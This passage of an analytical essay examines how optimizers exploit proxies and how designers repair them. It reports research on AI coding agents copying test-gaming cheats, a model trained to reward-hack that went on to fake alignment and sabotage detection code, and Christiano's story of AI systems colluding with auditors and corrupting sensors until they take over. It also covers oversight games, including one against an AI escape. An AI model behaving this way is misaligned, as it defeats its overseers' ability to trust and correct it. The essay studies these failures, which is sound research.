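Suppose a task favours the overseer enough that it wins 91% of the time against an equal and half the time against an opponent 400 points stronger. If a model halfway between them is added as an intermediate overseer, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three evenly spaced intermediate models, each of the four steps succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. More steps make each one easier, but the chance of overall success can still fall because every step must succeed. If the task favours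 neither side, adding even one intermediate model cuts the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

For the games they tested, Engels and colleagues estimate that nested oversight across a 400-point gap succeeds as follows:

| Game | Overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
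| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. The games are crude models of real supervision, and a developer could keep the gap smaller or combine several checks. Still, the fivefold difference between the best and worst results suggests that designers gain a lot by choosing forms of supervision that favour the overseer.

Christiano has also described how AI-assisted repair could fail. In his 2021 *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, AI systems run factories, investments and defence, and people judge them by results because they no longer understand the details. In the early exploits, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and drones in a war game let an enemy take a city while corrupted communications show that all is well.

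Repair works at first, as people audit the auditors, add satellites and hundreds of cameras, and penalize fraud even when they discover it late. AI systems learn to avoid anything that would eventually look suspicious. Other AI systems then build and maintain the sensors, the accounting and the regulations, until no human understands how they work. Christiano's undated talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives one reason to expect this. People who deploy an AI system today usually have to understand the field it will work in, but AI may take over deployment too.

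The story's designers have plenty of help finding exploits. They train AI watchdogs to warn of danger, and for a time the warnings lead to real improvements. But a watchdog trained to produce frightening stories can always produce one, and eventually people can't tell which are real. Some auditors say nothing is wrong, while more sceptical ones always insist on a problem they can't demonstrate in terms a person would understand. In the end, machines seize or destroy the sensors, and every report still looks perfect. Building better sensors would have required people to recognize good new ideas for them, which by then was "hopelessly slow" compared with the automated world.

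Christiano wrote this as a pessimistic case. He assumed that alignment was somewhat harder than he expected, and he thought people would probably have more time and make more progress than the story describes. The story says little about AI systems that work on alignment. But Christiano said in the comments that the AI systems in it had been trained with methods such as debate, or better ones, so amplified oversight had been tried and had not been enough.

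A reader asked why an inspector AI wouldn't expose the final plan and collect a reward. Christiano replied that if people could understand such a warning, they would train systems to give it. His story therefore requires a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to humans even after someone has pointed out every catch. The disagreement with his more hopeful view is largely about how soon such exploits would appear. The Debate results are mildly encouraging, since stronger debaters didn't become harder to judge. But the questions in that game came from ordinary tests with known answers, and a judge deciding whether an incomprehensible factory makes widgets or weapons has no known answer to rely on.

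## Deployment scale and the speed of human repair

Designers who understand every exploit can still fall behind if exploits appear faster than they can patch them. If optimizers find 2 exploits a month and designers take 3 months to patch each one, about 6 are live at any time. If optimizers find 200 a month, designers have to patch each one in just under a day to keep the number at 6.

The harm also depends on how many optimizers use each exploit. Suppose many copies of an AI agent each use an exploit once a day, and each use does $10 of damage and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being noticed. On average, the copies use the exploit 10,000 times and do $100,000 of damage before the designers learn of it. A hundred copies take 100 days to do this, and 100,000 copies take less than two and a half hours. The larger group does damage faster but also reveals the exploit sooner, so the average damage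 before discovery is the same.

Once an exploit is discovered, more copies only add to the harm. If the patch takes 30 days, 100 copies do another $30,000 of damage before it arrives, and 100,000 copies do another $30 million. The average harm per exploit is h/p + nhF, where h is the harm per use, p is the chance that a use gets noticed, n is the number of uses per day, and F is the number of days from discovery to a working patch. Only the second term grows with n.

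Scale therefore adds little to the harm per exploit when discovery takes longer than repair, but a great deal when repair takes longer. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change every copy at once. If that cuts F to one day, the 100,000 copies do $1 million of damage after discovery instead of $30 million. A developer that lets customers download the model has to wait for each customer to install the new version, and some never will.

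Wide deployment speeds up the discovery of an exploit only if someone can recognize it. If the same automated checker reviews every copy and has a blind spot for the exploit, a million uses may be no more likely to expose it than one.

More copies also find more exploits. If ten times as many copies find ten times as many exploits and share them all, the harm after discovery grows a hundredfold, and F has to fall to a hundredth of its old value to compensate. In practice the growth is probably slower, because similar systems tend to find the same exploits. When OpenAI used a model to find and patch nearly 1,000 security flaws in the Linux kernel, people were already publicly discussing a third of them, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

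### Schneier on speed, scale and scope

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) argued that governments cannot speed up their repairs enough. He used "hack" for any clever, unintended use of a system that subverts its rules at someone else's expense, so the word covers tax loopholes as well as computer break-ins. Human hackers need expertise, time and luck, and most worry about their reputation or punishment, but Schneier expected AI to remove these limits.

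Speed matters because an AI system might search the whole tax code in days or seconds, while a team of accountants would need months or years. Scale matters because software can repeat a trick for everyone who wants it. Schneier's early example is DoNotPay, an automated service that had helped overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets. He uses "scope" to mean the range of decisions that people hand to AI, such as those about loans, parole and job applications. The more of these decisions AI systems make, the more damage a hack of one can do.

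The institutions that deal with loopholes have developed at the pace of human hackers. Some loopholes also have no one clearly responsible for them. American technology companies used the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" to shift profits to tax havens. This loophole arose from the interaction of tax laws in several countries, so no single legislature had written it.

Schneier offered two replies to his own argument. The first was that an AI system needs precise rules and feedback to search for hacks, and laws are ambiguous. The SocioHack experiments weaken this reply, because their language models searched real regulations for loopholes using only ordinary prose. His second reply was that developers can search software for flaws before releasing it, much as he proposed testing draft laws. He expected a dangerous transition while old code and laws remained in use, but thought defence would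 eventually win.

*The Coming Hackastrophe*, by the economist Robin Hanson, reports the view of security experts that holes in insecure software are much easier to find and exploit than to patch, so attackers gain more from AI than defenders do. Hanson expects AI to help companies rewrite their software with safer designs, but that takes time.

An exploit that is found quickly doesn't always cause harm quickly. A company that learns of a tax loophole in seconds may still need months to set up the right subsidiaries, and it files its return once a year. Schneier's argument applies best where an AI system can both find an exploit and use it, as in financial trading or attacks on software.

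### What the software figures show

Software security offers the best measurements of such a race, because researchers record when people disclose, attack and fix a flaw. Its defenders also have to repair weaknesses before too many people exploit them, although attackers want to get into a computer rather than score well on a proxy.

Attackers have become much faster at exploiting flaws. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means attacks began before a patch was available. Because this is an average, a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could pull it below the figure for a typical flaw.

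Defenders have not kept up. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which covers an annual study of data breaches. Organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, making this the most common way into a system for the first time in the study's 19 years.

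*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports figures from Qualys, a security company that supplied some of Verizon's data, and counts each affected system as a separate case. Over four years, the number of cases involving flaws on the government's list rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. Defenders reduced the share still open after 28 days from about 45% to 35%, but the number still open grew about sixfold, from 31 million to 184 million. To hold it at 31 million, they would have had to leave only 6% open.

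Abbasi also reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at 9 days. This is much lower than Verizon's 43 days, probably because Abbasi's figure counts individual systems, while Verizon's counts how long an organization takes to finish the whole job. Verizon suggested that repair may be approaching a "speed of light", a limit on any process that depends on human assessment, scheduled changes and approvals. Qualys sells security tools and recommends automated repair, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but that interest doesn't easily explain the growth in the backlog.

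AI does not account for most of this. The figures describe 2025, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the security firm Mandiant still traced the vast majority of that year's successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. The surge in flaws found by AI came afterwards. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's public disclosures had passed 100,000 by 13 November 2026, more than double the total for 2025. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November alone, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025.

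Most of these flaws will probably never hurt anyone. Attackers are known to have used 1,363 of the 100,000, or about one in 73. If defenders knew in advance which ones mattered, they could ignore nearly all the rest. But they have less time to find out. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 days in 2025.

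AI has so far sped up finding flaws more than the work that follows. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes a team at Arizona State University that found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel with older GPT models. Better workflows raised this to about 600, and training on known flaws to about 1,000. The team could no longer keep up with reporting them, because a proper report includes detailed research and a proposed fix.

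Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. His slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) explain that several people often run the same tools and report the same flaw to his team. Each report takes the team hours or days to assess. Once they have confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

### Patches that break things

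Defenders can shorten the patch cycle by testing less, but hurried patches cause failures of their own. Even with the same testing, more patches mean more outages. If each patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage, 2 patches a month cause one about every four years on average, while 200 a month cause about two every month.

Over about a week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose network fault stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. The Trump administration saw no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Experts and officials told Reuters that the rush to patch was probably a major factor. One security executive said that emergency patches go into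 core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on.

The evidence for this explanation is still thin. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix, but it had begun installing that fix over the summer, so this doesn't look like an emergency patch that went wrong overnight. JPMorgan blamed a software bug. The cluster of five failures could also be partly coincidence.

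Whether to test a patch before deploying it depends on how much harm the delay would cause. Suppose testing takes five days, and skipping it adds a 2% risk of a $100 million outage, an expected cost of $2 million. If the exploit does $1 million of damage a day, skipping the tests saves $5 million and is worth the risk. If it does $100,000 a day, skipping them saves only $500,000, so the designers should test first. Deploying every patch untested would be the wrong choice for most flaws.

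### Whether flaws run out

If a program contains a limited number of flaws, finding them faster eventually solves the problem. Mozilla thinks its Firefox browser is close to this point. *The zero-days are numbered*, a Mozilla post, concludes that "the defects are finite." It reports that one Anthropic model led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox, and that an early version of its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, led to fixes for 271 more. An elite human researcher could have found any of these bugs, which Mozilla takes as a sign that better models won't keep revealing new kinds of bugs.

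The record at curl is less clear. Mythos scanned curl's 176,000 lines of code in May 2026, and Stenberg judged only one finding to be a security flaw, a minor one, according to AISLE, another company that scans curl. But the project's October release fixed 22 flaws, including one serious enough to bring the release forward by a few weeks, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). On 5 November an Anthropic scanner reported 45 more. It rated 44 of them as low severity and one as medium, so the remaining flaws may be getting less dangerous, even though scanners are still finding them.

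*Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, proposes a useful test of whether the tools have found nearly all the old flaws. If they have, newly reported flaws should mostly be in recently written code, so their average age should fall towards zero. A falling number of reports is weaker evidence, because people may have stopped looking.

New code also adds new flaws. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws, its developers add 10 a month, and finders remove 20% of the remaining flaws each month. The finders remove 200 in the first month, but the total eventually levels off at 50, where the 10 they remove each month match the 10 added. If AI then helps the developers write five times as much code with the same density of flaws, the total rises to 250. Mozilla also warns in a footnote that AI-written code may become too complex for people to understand and that its bugs may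 become harder to find.

Exploits of a proxy are less likely to run out than software flaws. A memory error in a browser is a defect no matter who uses the browser, and fixing it rarely creates a similar one. Loopholes in a regulation depend on what people can think of and have the resources to do, so a more capable optimizer can exploit more of them, and each new rule may create others. The SocioHack model was still finding exploits after 100 rounds of patches, although its best scores came earlier.

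### How a shortcut spreads between agents

The model at the start of this section assumes that copies share their exploits. In November 2026, Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested how readily AI coding agents do so. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. Vaid told the agents not to try to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing the expected answer into its code.

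Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled as accepted or rejected. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 4% among those that saw only honest work, and 7% among agents working alone.

The contrast between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat, because it comes from live teams, where some problems may have made every member more likely to cheat. When Vaid planted the cheats, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the same model. The starting rate was high because the agents were told that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, which alone led many to cheat. In an older model, gpt-4.1, one planted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%.

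A late correction helped only a little. When a note in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. Timing also mattered for warnings. After an honest teammate warned the others in a chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted.

Agents can spread a repair through the same channel that spreads an exploit. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents kept quiet. When they posted warnings, it was 12% after three rounds. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record). This difference nearly disappeared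 when a new agent took over with only the old one's notes.

Not every model copies the cheats it sees. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But results vary with the setting. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) points out that an agent must be both able and willing to copy a cheat, and Vaid notes that in that study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's tasks were also all programming problems with one faulty test, which made them impossible to pass honestly.

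METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had shared information with each other, so developers can't assume that agents will stay isolated.

### Why established metrics are hard to change

A software company can release a patch as soon as it is ready, but a widely used metric usually changes on a schedule. If an exam authority revises its rules once a year, an exploit that appears at a random time stays open for six months on average. An average of 12 exploits are therefore open at once if 2 appear each month, and 1,200 if 200 appear each month.

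The revision schedule is slow because so many people depend on the metric. Schools choose courses, car makers design engines and employers set bonuses around the existing rules, often years ahead. Each revision also breaks the comparison with earlier results, so anyone who uses the metric to track progress loses part of the record. Revisions disrupt honest users as well as those who exploit the metric.

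Most of the work of a revision may fall to its users rather than its designer. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs Mythos found. A smaller organization can't do that, so it has good reason to ask for fewer changes, even when each is an improvement.

The harm from a bad metric also grows with the number of people who rely on it, so cost alone doesn't explain the resistance to fixing it. Resistance also depends on who gains and who loses. Suppose an exploit costs each of a million people $20 a year and earns each of ten companies $1 million. Closing it would save the public $20 million and cost the companies $10 million. Yet each company could justify a large lobbying budget to keep it open, while few people would even write a letter to save $20. Car makers' campaign against the correction for plug-in hybrids followed this pattern. Some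 loopholes start with lobbyists, who, according to Schneier, constantly try to insert provisions into tax law for their clients.

Delaying a repair strengthens opposition to it. *Hacking the Tax Code*, on Schneier's website, describes loopholes that nobody patches or explicitly approves and that slowly become normal practice. By then companies have hired staff and made investments that depend on them. *Everything Is Hackable* (2023), on the same site, warns that a loophole can become so entrenched that politics prevents its repair.

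Authorities can act much faster when a trick is new and one body has the power to rule on it. After the US Congress limited a deduction for property taxes in 2017, some people planned to pay their 2018 bills before the limit took effect. The tax authority ruled before the year ended that most such payments would not qualify. It did not need a new law, and nobody had yet built a business on the trick.

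## Repairs that do not depend on naming the exploit

The tax authority's quick ruling dealt with one trick and left people free to look for the next. A designer has to find and describe an exploit before banning it. Other repairs avoid that requirement by changing how someone judges the optimizer's behaviour, what the optimizer can see, how hard it searches, which options it may use or what it learns.

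### Rules that judge purpose

A general anti-avoidance rule lets a tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that follows the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. British judges once defended such arrangements, as when Lord Clyde wrote in 1929 that nobody had to help the tax collector "put the largest possible shovel into his stores". HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) quotes this as the approach Parliament has since rejected.

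The UK rule, in the *Finance Act 2013*, applies when a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement and the arrangement is abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Courts consider whether the result fits the policy behind the law, whether the steps are contrived, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming. HMRC, the tax authority, has to show that nobody could reasonably consider the arrangement reasonable, so its own view that the arrangement is unreasonable is not enough. The rule also covers schemes that exploit a defect in another anti-avoidance rule, so it can apply to loopholes that earlier patches created.

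A Canadian case shows how such a rule works. A drug research company had about $90 million in unused losses and tax credits but too little income to use them. Under Canadian law, after someone acquires control of a company, its old losses can't be set against profits from a different kind of business. In 2008 an investment firm gained great influence over the company without taking a majority of the voting shares. The company became an investment business and claimed nearly $65 million of the losses and credits. In *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada denied the deductions by seven votes to one because the investor had achieved the "functional equivalent" of control.

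Nobody had to predict that particular deal, but the ruling came 15 years later, after a lower court had found no abuse. York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023) notes that the rule inevitably makes tax planning less certain, which also affects honest businesses.

The British process is also slow. In *Wired Orthodontics Limited v The Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs*, which the First-tier Tribunal decided in 2023, two directors had received £300,000 of gold from their company in 2014 and sold it immediately. The scheme relied on a gap in an anti-avoidance law. HMRC generally has to consult an independent panel before it can use the general rule, according to Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel*. The panel called this scheme unreasonable in 2017. Six years later, the tribunal decided the gold was ordinary taxable pay, so it never considered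 the general rule.

Cancelling the benefit may not deter people from trying. Suppose a scheme saves £100,000 in tax and costs £15,000 in fees, and HMRC defeats half of all such schemes. If users of defeated schemes only have to pay the tax, the average user gains £35,000. If they also have to pay a penalty equal to the tax, the average user loses £15,000.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply similar reasoning to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They compare a reward function to an incomplete contract, which cannot specify what to do in every situation. A robot that earns reward for carrying boxes might knock over a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around it, even if the contract didn't mention vases, because courts and social norms fill the gaps with implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can recognize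 and follow such terms.

Their argument is an analogy and a research agenda rather than a tested method. Language models have now learned many of the relevant norms, but the worker also expects consequences for breaking the vase. An AI grader could supply those consequences much faster than a court. But the grader's judgments would be another proxy, and a stronger optimizer could learn to make contrived steps look ordinary. If human courts did the judging, the optimizer could also produce more schemes than judges have time to review.

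### Hidden and randomized metrics

A school that doesn't know which topics will be on a test can't prepare only for those topics. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, 2018) analyses this kind of secrecy using a model in which a worker divides effort between two tasks and privately knows which is easier. The employer wants both done, but a worker who knows the pay formula can favour the easier one. Uncertainty about the formula gives the worker a reason to divide effort more evenly.

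For example, a teacher has ten hours to divide between algebra and geometry and finds algebra slightly easier to teach. A coin toss selects one topic for the test, and the teacher earns one point for each hour spent on it. A teacher who spends all ten hours on algebra earns either 10 points or none, while one who spends five hours on each topic is certain to earn 5. Both plans average 5 points, so a teacher who dislikes risk will split the time.

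Ederer and colleagues found that opacity makes effort more balanced but exposes the worker to more risk for the same total effort. It is more likely to be worth that price when:

- the employer needs both tasks done together;
- the worker only slightly prefers one of them;
- the worker strongly dislikes risk;
- the measures of performance have small errors, or errors that tend to move together.

Opacity can also be unfair. If one teacher covers only algebra and another only geometry, both neglect half the course, but one earns 10 points and the other none. Neither can plan around the rule or easily challenge it.

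The evidence for these repairs is mostly theoretical, but varied road trips did make emissions tests harder to game. Audit questions in exams also use unpredictability.

Risk aversion matters less in AI training, because standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward. An AI system in the teacher's position would spend all ten hours on algebra, since the average score is the same either way and algebra is slightly easier. Randomizing the weights would therefore work no better than publishing their average. A designer could instead reward the lower of the two scores, which encourages balance without secrecy but requires measuring both topics every time. Random checks can still save money, because a designer can run one check per attempt, drawn from a pool of 100, and all 100 will affect the average reward.

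A strong optimizer can also infer a hidden rule from its scores. If there are 1,000 possible rules and each attempt eliminates half of those remaining, ten attempts are enough to identify the right one. Xiaomi's model made about 750,000 attempts in one training run. A metric that never affects the reward stays hidden much longer, but it can only reveal gaming, not discourage it.

### Limited optimization

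Designers can also keep a flawed proxy and optimize it less. This can work because true quality rises before it falls in Gao and colleagues' curves. However, designers need to know when to stop without measuring true quality. Jacek Karwowski and colleagues proposed a stopping rule with a mathematical guarantee in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

Each way a system could act can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often the system takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a shape with flat sides, and the proxy and the true reward each correspond to a direction. If the angle between these directions is less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. This can change when the system reaches a side of the shape and has to move along it. The proxy still rises, but the path no longer follows the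 proxy's direction and may lower the true reward.

If the designer knows that the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction differ by at most 30 degrees, the path can safely turn up to 60 degrees from the proxy's direction. It is then at most 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, so the true reward can't fall. The rule stops training before the path turns any further.

This caution can end training while the system is still improving on the true reward. A path that has turned by 70 degrees might be 100 degrees from the true reward, where continuing does harm, or only 40 degrees away, where stopping gives up an improvement. The worse the proxy might be, the sooner training has to stop. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward could be as large as 80 degrees, the path can turn by only 10, and the system may learn very little.

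Another way to limit optimization is to keep the system close to known behaviour. If no output may be more than ten times as likely as it was under an earlier reference version, a harmful output that the reference produces once in a million attempts will appear at most once in 100,000. The usual penalty on divergence from the reference, βD, is weaker because it restricts the average change rather than the change in each output. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that such penalties often make the trained model perform worse.

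Greater capability and wider deployment weaken both protections. A stronger system may be able to take actions the designer did not consider when estimating the angle. And if a million copies each act once a day, a rate of one in 100,000 still allows ten harmful outputs a day.

### Permitting only approved strategies

Yudkowsky suggested that an AI system choose only among strategies and goals in narrow categories that people have approved, instead of among everything they haven't banned, which is the usual default. This would rule out exploits that nobody has imagined.

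When England shortened its list of approved GCSE equivalents, it removed many easy options at once, but the European Computer Driving Licence still counted and became the next exploit. Officials had approved it without foreseeing how schools would use it to gain points.

Approving each action separately also leaves combinations of actions unchecked. With 20 approved actions, an AI agent can form about 10 trillion different ten-step plans. The Canadian company's deal likewise followed the wording of the law but produced a result the law was meant to prevent. Approving only complete plans closes this gap, but then the agent can only do what people have already thought of.

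That loss is large when AI is used to find something new, such as a drug or an algorithm. A list of approved engine designs could have prevented Formula One's compression-ratio dispute, but it would also have excluded new combustion systems that the FIA might welcome. The trade-off gets worse as optimizers improve, because more of their value lies in unfamiliar strategies and they get better at finding harmful combinations of familiar ones. They may also get better at persuading people to extend the list.

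### Changing what a model learns from an exploit

Developers can also accept that a model will sometimes cheat in training and try to limit what it learns from cheating. This matters because learning to cheat can lead a model to other misconduct, as Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues). They used artificial documents or prompts to teach a model ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with RL in real Anthropic coding environments where those tricks worked.

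When the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims, although nobody had trained it to do these things. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. One plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat are often untrustworthy in other ways, so training it to cheat strengthened those other traits.

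Inoculation prompting tries to keep a model that learns to cheat during training from misbehaving more widely. Developers add a training instruction that permits the cheating, so that cheating no longer implies bad character, and remove the instruction before they use the model. In Anthropic's experiment, adding a single line reduced the wider misconduct by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

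*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar effect in Llama-3.3-70B trained on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. On a combined score for misconduct, models that learned to cheat without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated models also cheated, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. The paper cites another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit.

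They then tried to inoculate the model in advance with about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model described reward hacking more favourably. But once it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than it did without the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. Changing how a model describes an exploit therefore doesn't reliably change what it learns from using it.

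Inoculation can also reduce performance. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once they removed the instruction, but that penalties and cleaner training data preserved more of the model's real ability.

A more serious problem is that the bad behaviour may return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, and inoculated it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without inoculation, models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of responses. Most inoculated models rarely or never did so without a special instruction, but restoring the training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, brought the persona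 back in some models. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought it back.

These models learned from text they had not written, whereas in RL a model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Misconduct then returned only with the exact training instruction, in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including reasoning in the training data also helped in some tests. Neither change eliminated the problem, and training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not help in a related test.

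The risk varies by model and training data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of these experiments with Qwen3-32B and found 3 misaligned answers among 721, in line with the low rate Dubiński and colleagues reported for that case. That test used only eight questions and one training run.

Researchers are looking for ways to predict and remove the triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts which revive the behaviour tend to produce an internal state similar to the one produced by the training instruction. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similar wording did, so developers could use it to search for triggers. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a repair that trains the model to respond normally when the inoculation instruction returns. *Inoculation Midtraining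 with Learned Neologisms* (2026) shows that choosing an unusual trigger isn't enough. It used an invented word, but ordinary synonyms and even negated versions of the instruction often revived misconduct too.

A more capable model might detect that a customer's task resembles its training tasks and infer that the permission to cheat still applies. Inoculation also does not repair the proxy, so training puts little pressure on a model to learn the task if it can earn full reward by cheating.

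### What someone still has to notice

A purpose-based rule removes the need to predict an exploit, but someone still has to discover it afterwards. HMRC can't challenge a scheme it doesn't know about. The repair in *IR3* has a similar limit, because it needs a small set of known hacked answers as a guide to what to look for. Beigi and colleagues infer what reward a trained model has been pursuing, then remove or penalize the parts that encourage hacking. They identified those parts with more than 90% precision and kept the model's abilities within 3% of the original.

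Hidden checks, limited optimization and lists of approved strategies can all stop an exploit that nobody notices. They depend on judgments made beforehand, such as which outcomes to check, how far the proxy might diverge from the goal and which strategies are safe. To use Karwowski and colleagues' rule, for instance, the designer must estimate the largest possible angle between the proxy and the goal, which can't be calculated from the proxy alone. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and someone has to notice the harm.

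Developers could use inoculation in every training environment, including those whose loopholes they haven't found. However, Jose and Stastny point out that inoculation can speed up reward hacking, so using it everywhere would also encourage cheating in environments where the model might otherwise have learned the task. To avoid this, developers must identify which environments are flawed, either by noticing the gaming or by finding the loophole themselves.
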